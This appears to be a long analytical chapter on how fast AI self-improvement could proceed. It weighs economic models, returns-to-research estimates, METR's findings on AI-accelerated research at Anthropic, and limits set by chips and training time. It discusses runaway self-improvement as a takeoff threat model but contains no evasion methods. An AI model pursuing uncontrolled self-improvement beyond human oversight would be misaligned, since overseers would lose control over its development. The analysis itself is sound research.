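Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small improvements spread across the whole economy, and only rarely from one large insight. A chip company, for example, relies on makers of lenses, chemicals and software, who rely on suppliers of their own. A project that gets much better at its own work still has to buy, copy or reinvent everything else, and its rivals can usually buy or copy what it has done. If a project that produces 1% of the improvements its field depends on doubles its output, the whole field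 moves only 1% faster. The project would have to become 101 times as productive to double the field's speed on its own.

One of his precedents was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s it built computer tools partly so that its staff could use them to build better tools. This was a real feedback loop, and many of the laboratory's ideas spread through the computer industry, but it never came close to outgrowing that industry.

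The argument is weaker for a company that can do most of the relevant work itself. Engelbart's tools helped his staff with a small part of the work of making better computers, while an AI that could do all of AI research would contribute much more to its own improvement. Yudkowsky also expected progress to be uneven, because a search for improvements can find only small gains for a long time and then reach a point where large ones are easy to find. But even a company with an AI that does excellent research would depend on others for chips and electricity, and its competitors might have an AI nearly as good.

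Many companies could share in very fast growth, so Hanson's argument does not by itself imply that a takeoff would last decades. He had separate reasons for expecting a long wait. In 2012 he reported asking a few AI researchers how far their fields had advanced towards human ability in twenty years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total. Progress since then has been far too fast for that estimate to be much use now.

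He also has an explanation for why automation might stay gradual even while computing power grows exponentially. *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, an essay on the blog From the New World, quotes him as saying that the computing power needed for different tasks follows a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve when plotted in powers of ten. Suppose one standard deviation is a factor of 1,000, and computing power doubles every year. Machines would then take about twenty years to go from doing 16% of tasks to doing 84%. However, nobody knows how wide the real curve is, and people who expect a takeoff within months reject the calculation's assumption that AI does not speed up improvements in computing power or software.

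The same essay argues that every research field eventually reaches diminishing returns, and that companies can already reinvest their earnings in improving themselves, yet don't grow forever. It concludes from this that the probability of runaway self-improvement is far below 0.01%. That is much too confident, because no earlier field produced tools that could do the researchers' thinking. We can't infer from the history of those fields what would happen if one did. The history is still a good reason to expect improvements in AI to become harder to find.

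### Weak links

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that if producing something requires many tasks and people can't easily substitute one for another, output depends mainly on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. For example, machines made farms vastly more productive, and food became a small share of rich countries' spending. Doubling farm productivity again would therefore do much less for the economy than it once would have.

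In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones applied similar reasoning to research. If AI does 90% of research work instantly and the other 10% takes as long as before, research goes ten times as fast, and making the AI better at the first 90% doesn't speed it up further. In general, if AI makes part of the work instant, the speed-up is one divided by the share that remains.

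| Share of research time that AI makes instant | Speed-up | Time needed for twenty years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 10 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 2 years |
| 99% | 100 times | about 10 weeks |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | about a week |

These are upper limits. If AI did the first 90% ten times as fast instead of instantly, research would go only about 5.3 times as fast. To fit twenty years of research into Vinge's 100 hours, AI would have to cut every 1,750 hours, roughly a researcher's working year, to about one hour, and a single slow experiment could take longer than that.

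But AI may learn to do the remaining 10% too. If it takes over half of that, research goes twenty times as fast, and if it then takes over half of the rest, forty times. The weak links limit the speed of research at any given moment, but the limit rises as AI learns to do more. Aghion, Jones and Jones themselves show that fully automating research could, in some of their models, make growth approach infinity within a finite time, though they also list reasons why this might not happen.

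If AI takes over half of the remaining research work every two years, research speed doubles every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it is steady exponential growth. A runaway requires each halving to take less time than the last, which may be difficult if AI has already taken over the easy tasks and what remains is the work machines are worst at, or work that depends on scarce chips.

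Researchers can also sometimes avoid a slow task. An engineer who can simulate a part accurately doesn't have to build as many prototypes, so prototyping may take less time overall even if each prototype takes just as long to build. The simple formula leaves this out. Using it also requires identifying the slow tasks beforehand, and predictions about what machines will never do have often been wrong.

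*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that becoming good at most things requires practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. Learning more from each example would not help much where there are no examples. Simulations wouldn't solve the problem either, partly because automated researchers could not tell whether a model had succeeded at a task they didn't yet understand. If this is right, an AI might become superhuman at programming and still need years of real-world experience to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty. The argument is weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers.

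### Invention, application and adoption

If AI needs practice, its abilities will depend on how quickly people start using it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They call AI "normal" because they think it will remain subject to the usual constraints on technology and won't act as a separate species, though its effects could still be large.

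"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful applications, and getting people and organisations to adopt those applications. A company can announce a better model every few months while its customers take years to change how they work. Adoption is slow partly because organisations have to reorganise around a new technology to get much out of it. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and the flow of work around many small motors and changed how they trained their staff.

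Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that has seen this happen will reasonably want evidence from its own wards before it trusts another tool, even one built on a more intelligent model.

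*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Technologik, argues that claims that self-improving AI would rapidly transform society implicitly describe an entire economy that improves itself, with no physical or human constraints left. The author expects much better robots in the coming years, but thinks taking people out of both the digital and the physical economy would still take a long time.

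The economist Noah Smith questions whether adoption is always so gradual. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that a technology often has little effect until it is good enough to be worth using, and then quickly raises productivity in the places that adopt it. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines, and describes an invention as creating "a whole bunch of little local Singularities". The economy as a whole could still change slowly if the technology became worth using in different industries at different times. If AI became good enough for many industries at once, the economy might change much faster than it did with electricity.

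Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that the whole world would change in hours or days, but a much weaker reason to doubt rapid progress inside an AI company, which can use a new model at once.

### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and science fiction writer, questions whether an explosion would happen even inside the company. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026 on Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, he estimates that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, let alone run away. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI and expects progress to be incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology. But he argues that even fully automated research would not necessarily make each advance come sooner than the one before.

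Naam's estimate would put the strength of the present loop at about 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where a loop needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself. Suppose extra money or chips improve AI by 1%. At a strength of 0.2, the better AI brings a further improvement of 0.2%, which brings another 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. At a strength of 0.1, the total is 1.11%. The feedback makes every outside investment more productive, but progress soon fades if the investment stops growing.

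Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. His follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that OpenAI's use of tokens per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held at larger scales, doubling the number of experiments would take more than 1,000 times as many tokens. This comparison probably understates the benefit of AI, because researchers also use tokens to write code, read results and plan better experiments, and the number of experiments they can run may depend more on the supply of chips. Still, it shows that treating the amount of AI activity as a measure of research progress would be misleading.

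Naam also argues that OpenAI's models needed human help with much shorter research tasks than their coding test scores would suggest. Longer training and longer thinking bring steeply diminishing returns, so AI companies need ever more resources to keep the same pace. He notes that Anthropic credits more powerful AI with a key role in keeping up its current pace. This supports his view that progress is getting harder, but it also suggests the feedback loop already matters a good deal.

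He calls the calibration of his estimate "tentative", wants much better data, and says that a breakthrough could change the picture. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. The estimate covers only the software loop, in which AI researchers improve the methods that make AI better or cheaper to run, and leaves out the feedback loops in hardware, investment and economic growth. In his introduction to the essay, Smith calls the argument cogent but says it rests on many assumptions, and he remains agnostic. Writers also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things, as two economists warn in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about a paper they co-wrote on how AI may accelerate AI research.

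### How much a million researchers would add

In a follow-up, Naam questions the assumption that a huge number of AI researchers would make correspondingly rapid progress. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, if the software is otherwise unchanged. Naam thinks experiments with groups of AI agents show far smaller gains on hard problems. More agents can get through many separate problems sooner, but beyond some point, adding agents may do little to help the group solve a problem that all of them have failed to solve.

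Naam distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. If output grows with the square root of the input (an exponent of 0.5), doubling the output takes four times the input. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times the input, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are even weaker, because each doubling of the input adds only a fixed amount to the output. Naam reads the clearest evidence from larger groups as showing logarithmic returns or worse. He argues that such returns are too weak for a runaway if each doubling of software efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research than the last.

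He is right about the long run, but logarithmic returns could still allow a large temporary acceleration. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, each doubling of their number adds as much research as the original group did, and each doubling of efficiency requires 20% more research than the one before. The fifth and sixth doublings would then take only about 41% as long as the first. Later doublings would take longer, and the seventeenth would take longer than the first, but the software would be more than 65,000 times as efficient before the seventeenth began. With the flatter returns that Naam finds in some experiments, the acceleration would be smaller or might not happen at all.

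OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, in an 88-hour run, which suggests that large groups of agents can sometimes do remarkable things. Naam replies that nobody has yet measured how much the additional agents contributed. A fair test would give the same problem to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. He also concedes that there is less experimental evidence than he would like, and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result.

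### Evidence that progress has accelerated

In his September essay, Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR later spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that, as of October 2026, the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might explain why the acceleration started, but not why it lasted.

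The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* why this acceleration was hard to see from outside Anthropic. Someone who saw only the company's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. Data on its unreleased models made that much less plausible. METR also reported no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.

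It also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, notes that some critics complained about these redactions, and that others attributed Anthropic's gains to spending on computing power, which was growing even faster. Naam makes a similar objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

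Naam adds that progress on well-defined tests can exaggerate progress in ordinary research. Internal company data suggest that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts the OpenAI figure for faulty tools and unclear instructions. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If AI improves exponentially, five doublings would close a 32-fold gap, so the size of the gap matters less than whether performance on real work is doubling as quickly as performance on the tests. Naam says that performance on real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, but four months is a short period from which to infer a trend.

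The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, where AI went from struggling with simple addition to solving very hard problems within a few years. Smith quotes his argument that computers can also check results in AI research, so developers can give a model thousands of rounds of practice. Patel estimates that an automated researcher could do roughly fifty times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work about ten times as fast and never stop. Naam's evidence gives reason to doubt that fifty times as much work would bring fifty times as much progress, but it is less persuasive as evidence that AI will remain unable to do the work.

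METR's result allows a rough comparison with Naam's estimate. If the feedback loop contributed nothing before October 2025 and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration since, a doubling of the pace would imply a strength of about 0.4 in the simple loop described earlier. That is two to four times Naam's figure but still well below 1. The strength would be about 0.2 at the bottom of METR's range and about 0.5 at the top. These figures assume that the loop has had time to take full effect and that its strength stays constant. If its strength rises as AI takes over more of the research, a loop that is too weak to sustain itself today could later become strong enough.

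## Whether each round of self-improvement speeds up the next

The feedback loop can sustain itself only if each improvement raises the productivity of research by more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next one. Economists compare these two effects with a standard model, which also shows how the same takeoff could last months by one clock and hours by another.

### Jones's model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of how research improves technology. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in this form:

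growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^λ / (level of technology)^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work, twice as many make technology grow only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements get as technology advances. If β is 1, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve halves each time technology doubles.

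When people do all the research, steady growth requires more and more researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a way for technology, defined as algorithmic efficiency, to do some of the research that improves it. Better methods make AI more capable, and it then helps to find still better ones.

An improvement therefore affects later research in two ways. First, it directly makes the next discoveries easier or harder to find, whoever is looking. This effect contributes 1 − β to the loop strength, E, so if β is 0.5, it contributes 0.5. Second, it makes AI more capable, which speeds up research. The size of this effect is the product of its steps. If 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%, this effect contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. E is then 0.5 + 0.4 =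 0.9.

The rate of discovery here is the amount of improvement researchers add each month, not the percentage growth rate. Suppose efficiency is 100 and researchers add 5 units a month, so it grows by 5% a month. Efficiency then rises by 1%, to 101. If the monthly addition also rises by 1%, to 5.05, growth is still 5% and E is 1. If the addition rises by 2%, to 5.10, growth is slightly above 5% and E is 2. If it rises by only 0.5%, growth is slightly below 5% and E is 0.5.

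If the number of people and chips stays fixed, growth fades when E is below 1, continues exponentially when E is 1, and accelerates when E is above 1. If AI took over all the research while E was 0.8, progress might jump at first but would then slow. In practice, AI companies keep adding people and chips, so progress can be fast and steady for years even with E below 1.

### How long each doubling takes

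If E stays constant, each doubling of efficiency lets researchers make discoveries 2^E times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as much improvement. The next doubling therefore takes 2/2^E, or 2^(1−E), times as long as the one before. When E is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and when E is 1.1, it takes 93% as long. The 76% in Chan and colleagues' example corresponds to an E of about 1.4.

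Whenever E is constant and above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the first doubling takes 30 days and E is 2, the next ones take 15 days, 7.5 days and so on. The total approaches 60 days, at which point efficiency would in theory be infinite. If E is 1.1, this happens on day 448. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, a much stricter definition than Chan and colleagues use.

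Nothing real becomes infinite, so the calculation needs a ceiling. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that software could improve by a factor of about ten trillion (13 orders of magnitude, or about 43 doublings) before it reached effective physical limits. If ability keeps rising with efficiency as it has recently, they think this would produce roughly four jumps as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3, with roughly ten doublings in each. The ceiling is very uncertain, but it can be used to compare different loop strengths. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

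| Loop strength (E) | First ten doublings | 43rd doubling | All 43 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 418 days | 551 days | 21 years |
| 1 | 300 days | 30 days | 3.5 years |
| 1.1 | 224 days | 1.6 days | 425 days |
| 1.5 | 99 days | 1.2 seconds | 102 days |
| 2 | 60 days | 0.6 microseconds | 60 days |

If E is 2, the first ten doublings take up all but about the last 84 minutes of the 60 days. The other 33 doublings happen in those 84 minutes, and together they are worth more than three jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The takeoff therefore lasts two months if it is measured from the start of the first doubling, but only about an hour and a half if it is measured from the start of the eleventh.

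If the loop is weak, with an E of 1.1, the takeoff lasts months no matter when we start timing it. Vinge's 100 hours would cover only the last two doublings in software efficiency, compared with the last 39 at an E of 2. Two doublings make software four times as efficient, which is unlikely to take AI from human level to far beyond it.

The fastest cases would run into real limits well before the end. At an E of 2, the last doubling would take 0.6 microseconds. Light travels about 180 metres in that time, so chips at opposite ends of a large data centre could not exchange a signal before the doubling was over. Long before that, the speed of progress would depend on how long experiments and training runs take, which the formula leaves out.

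### What research has returned so far

Nobody can yet observe a fully automated research loop. The usual substitute is the return to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. If AI did all the research, and the amount of AI labour rose in proportion to efficiency, E would equal 1 + λ − β. E would then be above 1 exactly when r is above 1, although the two numbers generally differ.

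The best-known estimates come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that ideas were getting harder to find in several industries. They put the returns to research across the whole American economy at about 0.32, which means that doubling productivity took between eight and nine times as much research effort. If AI research had similar returns, the self-improvement loop would fade quickly.

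Erdil and colleagues question how well the data support that figure. American productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely that 66 yearly observations are about as informative for telling λ and β apart as three independent ones. Their tests could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Research presumably has some effect, but the data don't establish it, so anyone who uses the 0.32 is assuming it.

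Self-improvement could also run away even though ideas get harder to find. Chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep up their progress, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of research inputs doubles computing power per dollar about five times. If AI could supply all those inputs in proportion to available computing power, growth would easily accelerate. But chip research also needs expensive equipment, and they expect a lower return from extra thinking alone.

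Software is a closer comparison for AI self-improvement. Erdil and colleagues had the best data for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test and record its improvements publicly. They compared its gains in efficiency with the number of tests its developers ran each day. They also estimated returns for image recognition, for reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error), and for two older kinds of problem-solving software. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, and linear programming finds the best use of limited resources.

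| Field | Return to research (r) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1. The chess estimate is below 1, but the difference isn't statistically significant. For each of the other four fields, the calculation uses a single average rate of progress and a count of the people who published papers. Erdil and colleagues warn that with so little data they couldn't test whether Jones's model fits these fields.

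The estimate also depends on the method used. A quick way to estimate the return is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. For the chess program this gives about 2.4, nearly three times the more careful estimate, which was below 1. The shortcut works only if both growth rates have been steady for a long time.

Measuring the output is harder for modern AI. The report by Eth and Davidson for Forethought cites an OpenAI finding that the best image-recognition programs of 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power required for equally good results in 2012. This gain is easy to measure because the task stayed the same. It is much less clear how many doublings to count when developers turn a program that continues text into one that can hold a useful conversation.

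Davidson and Houlden adjusted the historical estimates to include kinds of progress that efficiency figures miss, and made several other corrections. Davidson and colleagues give the result as 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of thinking work, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 30 days, all 43 doublings take about nine months at 1.2 and eleven weeks at 3.6. At 0.4, the first ten alone take nearly 1,500 years. The range therefore includes both an explosion and no explosion, so 1.2 is not evidence that progress will probably take nine months.

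Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop alone would keep accelerating at about 50%. They raise it to about 75% if AI also takes over designing better chips, and to about 90% if robots also take over making them, setting aside obstacles such as regulation and war. These figures are judgements, partly because the data behind them are so poor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) likewise find that estimates for three areas of AI fall on both sides of 1, and they describe the measures of both research effort and its results as very imperfect.

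### A test for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether today's loop, in which people still do much of the research, is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many tests. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain since early 2025 at 9% a point, so they conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

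The 15% depends on two inputs. They take the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that a model gains 6.5 points each time its training compute rises by a factor of e, about 2.7, and they assume that better methods help as much as more compute does. One point then corresponds to an efficiency gain of 1/6.5, or about 15%. With a return of 1, efficiency that is 15% higher makes it 15% harder to keep up the same growth rate, so the extra point has to make research at least 15% more productive to compensate. (These are continuously compounded rates, and in ordinary terms the threshold is closer to 17%.)

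The 9% figure comes from spreading one reported gain over many points. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In April 2026, Anthropic published a survey in which its staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

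Taken at face value, the two figures put the loop at a little under 0.6 of the strength it needs. But the fourfold gain is the weakest part of the calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The figure is self-reported and comes from a survey that accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also covers only people's productivity, and research needs chips as well. If staff accounted for a third of research costs, and each input's share of costs matched its contribution, a fourfold gain in staff productivity would add only about 3% to total research effort for each point.

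Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported even lower gains, of between 1.4 and 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to 2% to 4% a point, or roughly 0.14 to 0.28 of the required strength. That is close to Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2, which he reached from different evidence. Most of the workers METR surveyed probably weren't AI researchers, so the agreement may be partly luck.

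An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, then each of the last eight was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of an extra point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The estimated return to research could be too high or too low. Estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from a factor of about 1.5, for small models and initial training only, to about 10, for the whole process of making a model. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold changes as follows.

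| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the current 9% would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, because companies are putting much more compute into AI researchers. If efficiency isn't improving faster to match, the return is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%. The calculation also divides one growth rate by another, a quick method that was wrong by a factor of almost three for the chess program.

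The assumption that better methods are as good as more compute is also doubtful. There is evidence that many methods work best in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help only up to a level set by the available compute, and further discoveries then add nothing until the company gets more chips. If reality is even partly like this, each new method adds less to AI's ability than the calculation assumes, and the threshold should be higher.

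Better AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of the calculation because it is slower and harder to measure. Combined with software improvements, it could make each round of progress speed up the next even if software alone would not, though probably not fast enough for a takeoff in days.

### What AI adds to AI research now

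Measures of AI's contribution to research differ widely, mainly because they count different things. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that its engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff thought AI made them about four times as productive. In the study discussed in the previous section, METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before.

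These figures cover different companies and periods, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gain gets smaller as the measure gets closer to actual progress in AI. One reason is that writing code is only part of the job, and a programmer who writes eight times as much code may not have eight times as many ideas worth coding. The 100-fold figure, like OpenAI's token use, measures activity rather than progress.

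The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR, which calculated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, from Anthropic's own index of test results, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look better. METR also noted that it could be underestimating future progress if AI takes over more research tasks.

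The same newspaper reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. A twelvefold gain would just about meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for the 16 points up to Opus 4.8, and a more capable model would need a larger gain. But twelvefold was the highest estimate in these polls. If everyone at the company were 12 times as productive and the pace only doubled, something other than labour would be holding research back.

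AI also still works mostly as an assistant. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own measure of how much it has automated. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nobody got any faster at the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. So if AI has really doubled the pace, much of the gain must come from AI helping people with the work they still lead. That agrees with METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI to assist them, though METR also saw signs that AI's more independent contributions could soon become important.

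Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default.

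Results from tests of particular research skills are similarly mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to improve a program's performance, but often fail at complicated debugging. Anthropic compared Claude's choices of next steps in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This suggests that AI is improving at judgement as well as writing code, although choosing a good next step is much easier than planning a year of research.

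### Growth spurts

Even if the loop becomes strong enough to sustain itself, it may later weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model development than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that later stalls.

One cause is the weak-link effect from the previous section, which also applies within training. Suppose AI can improve only the steps that use half of the compute. Even if it makes those steps a thousand times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other half.

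A spurt can also end because there is little left to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's maximum speed, it can at most double in speed. Filtering bad material out of training data may give only a single boost. Other methods have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. AI may also get better at designing the practice tasks that developers use to train later models, and it's less obvious where those gains would end.

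The easiest gains for AI are probably in work whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making a finished model run faster. Testing a new basic model design takes far more resources, because a design that works well at a small scale may fail at a large one. Rapid early progress on easily checked work would therefore be weak evidence about how long the acceleration would last. It would be more useful to know which methods AI is improving, and how close each is to its limit, than to have another estimate of the average speed-up.

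The acceleration could also be limited to the skills used in AI research, since AI needs only those to keep improving itself. Cunningham and colleagues show that its other abilities might not accelerate if successive gains in efficiency improve them less and less, for example because the data needed to learn them are scarce. But a system that was good only at AI research might discover how to learn new skills from very few examples, and its other abilities could then quickly start to accelerate too.

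## How short one round of improvement can be

The growth formulas in the previous section let doublings shrink to microseconds because they leave out the time it takes to carry out an improvement. Researchers, human or AI, have to think of a change, test it, build it into a working system and use that system to look for the next change. A takeoff of hours needs many such rounds within hours, or a few that each bring an enormous improvement. The minimum length of a round depends mostly on what the researchers are changing.

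### From new instructions to new factories

Developers can make the quickest changes after a model's main training run. They can write better instructions for the model, add software that splits long jobs into steps and gives the model tools (scaffolding), or train it for a short extra period (fine-tuning). Davidson and colleagues think developers could implement and test some of these changes within a day. Training a new leading model took about three months when they wrote in March 2025, about 22 times Vinge's 100 hours.

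Better chips take longer. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but a few new chips make little difference to a company that already has hundreds of thousands. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that the industry needs about a year to make as many chips as already exist if output keeps growing, or about 17 months if it stays constant. Exceeding the capacity of today's factories takes years because it requires building new ones.

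| What changes | What takes the time | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, scaffolding, light fine-tuning | Implementing and testing the change | A day or less for some changes |
| The model itself | Training run | Three months |
| Chip design | Making enough of the new chips | Many months to a year |
| Number of chip factories | Construction | Years |

AI might shorten all of these delays, for example by finding faster ways to build factories, but finding these would itself take time. A takeoff within days would therefore have to run almost entirely on existing chips.

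Davidson and colleagues call a takeoff of minutes, hours or days "very unlikely", mainly because compute is limited and new models take time to train. They add that even with very aggressive assumptions, one detailed model has takeoff lasting months. Their third argument is that language models have arguably reached human level by the standards of the older debate, yet superintelligence didn't follow within days. This argument is weaker, because most people who expect a fast takeoff think it will start when AI can do AI research, and today's systems still need people for much of that.

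### The highest speed that seems possible

In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues consider how fast progress could eventually become if only technical limits held it back. They measure progress by effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI methods use it. When they wrote, effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold increase took three years. They think effective compute could conceivably come to double every day or so. A thousandfold increase would then take about ten days, which is about 100 times as fast.

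Their main reason is that a single change made after training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in effective compute would. A 30-fold gain is nearly five doublings, and a developer might get it in a day. They expect such changes to have diminishing returns eventually, after which the time needed to train new models would again limit the speed of progress.

Even a doubling every day may be too slow for a hard takeoff. In 100 hours, effective compute would grow about 18-fold, or roughly four doublings. A jump like GPT-2 to GPT-3 takes about a thousandfold increase, or roughly ten doublings. For AI to go from human level to far beyond it in 100 hours, either the doublings would have to be much shorter than a day or the gap would have to be very small. Davidson and colleagues allow for shorter doublings if AI finds better changes to make after training.

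### If better methods shorten training

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson describe a three-month training time as a compromise between the price of computing power and the value of finishing sooner. If progress were very fast, a model that took three months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished, so developers would have a strong reason to train for less time.

Better methods would let researchers shorten training runs without getting a worse model. Suppose runs take two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. In the report's example, the company uses part of the gain to finish three times as fast and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. If it could repeat this every time, the runs would take 60 days, 20 days, just under a week and so on, and would total less than 90 days however many there were.

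The length of a round depends heavily on how the company divides each gain in efficiency. Suppose the first training run takes 90 days, the company keeps the same chips, and every round of research makes training ten times as efficient.

| Use of each tenfold gain | Length of the first three runs | All runs together | Growth in effective compute per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for speed | 90, 9 and 0.9 days | 100 days | None |
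| Split evenly | 90, 28 and 9 days | 132 days | 3.2-fold |
| All for ability | 90, 90 and 90 days | No limit | 10-fold |

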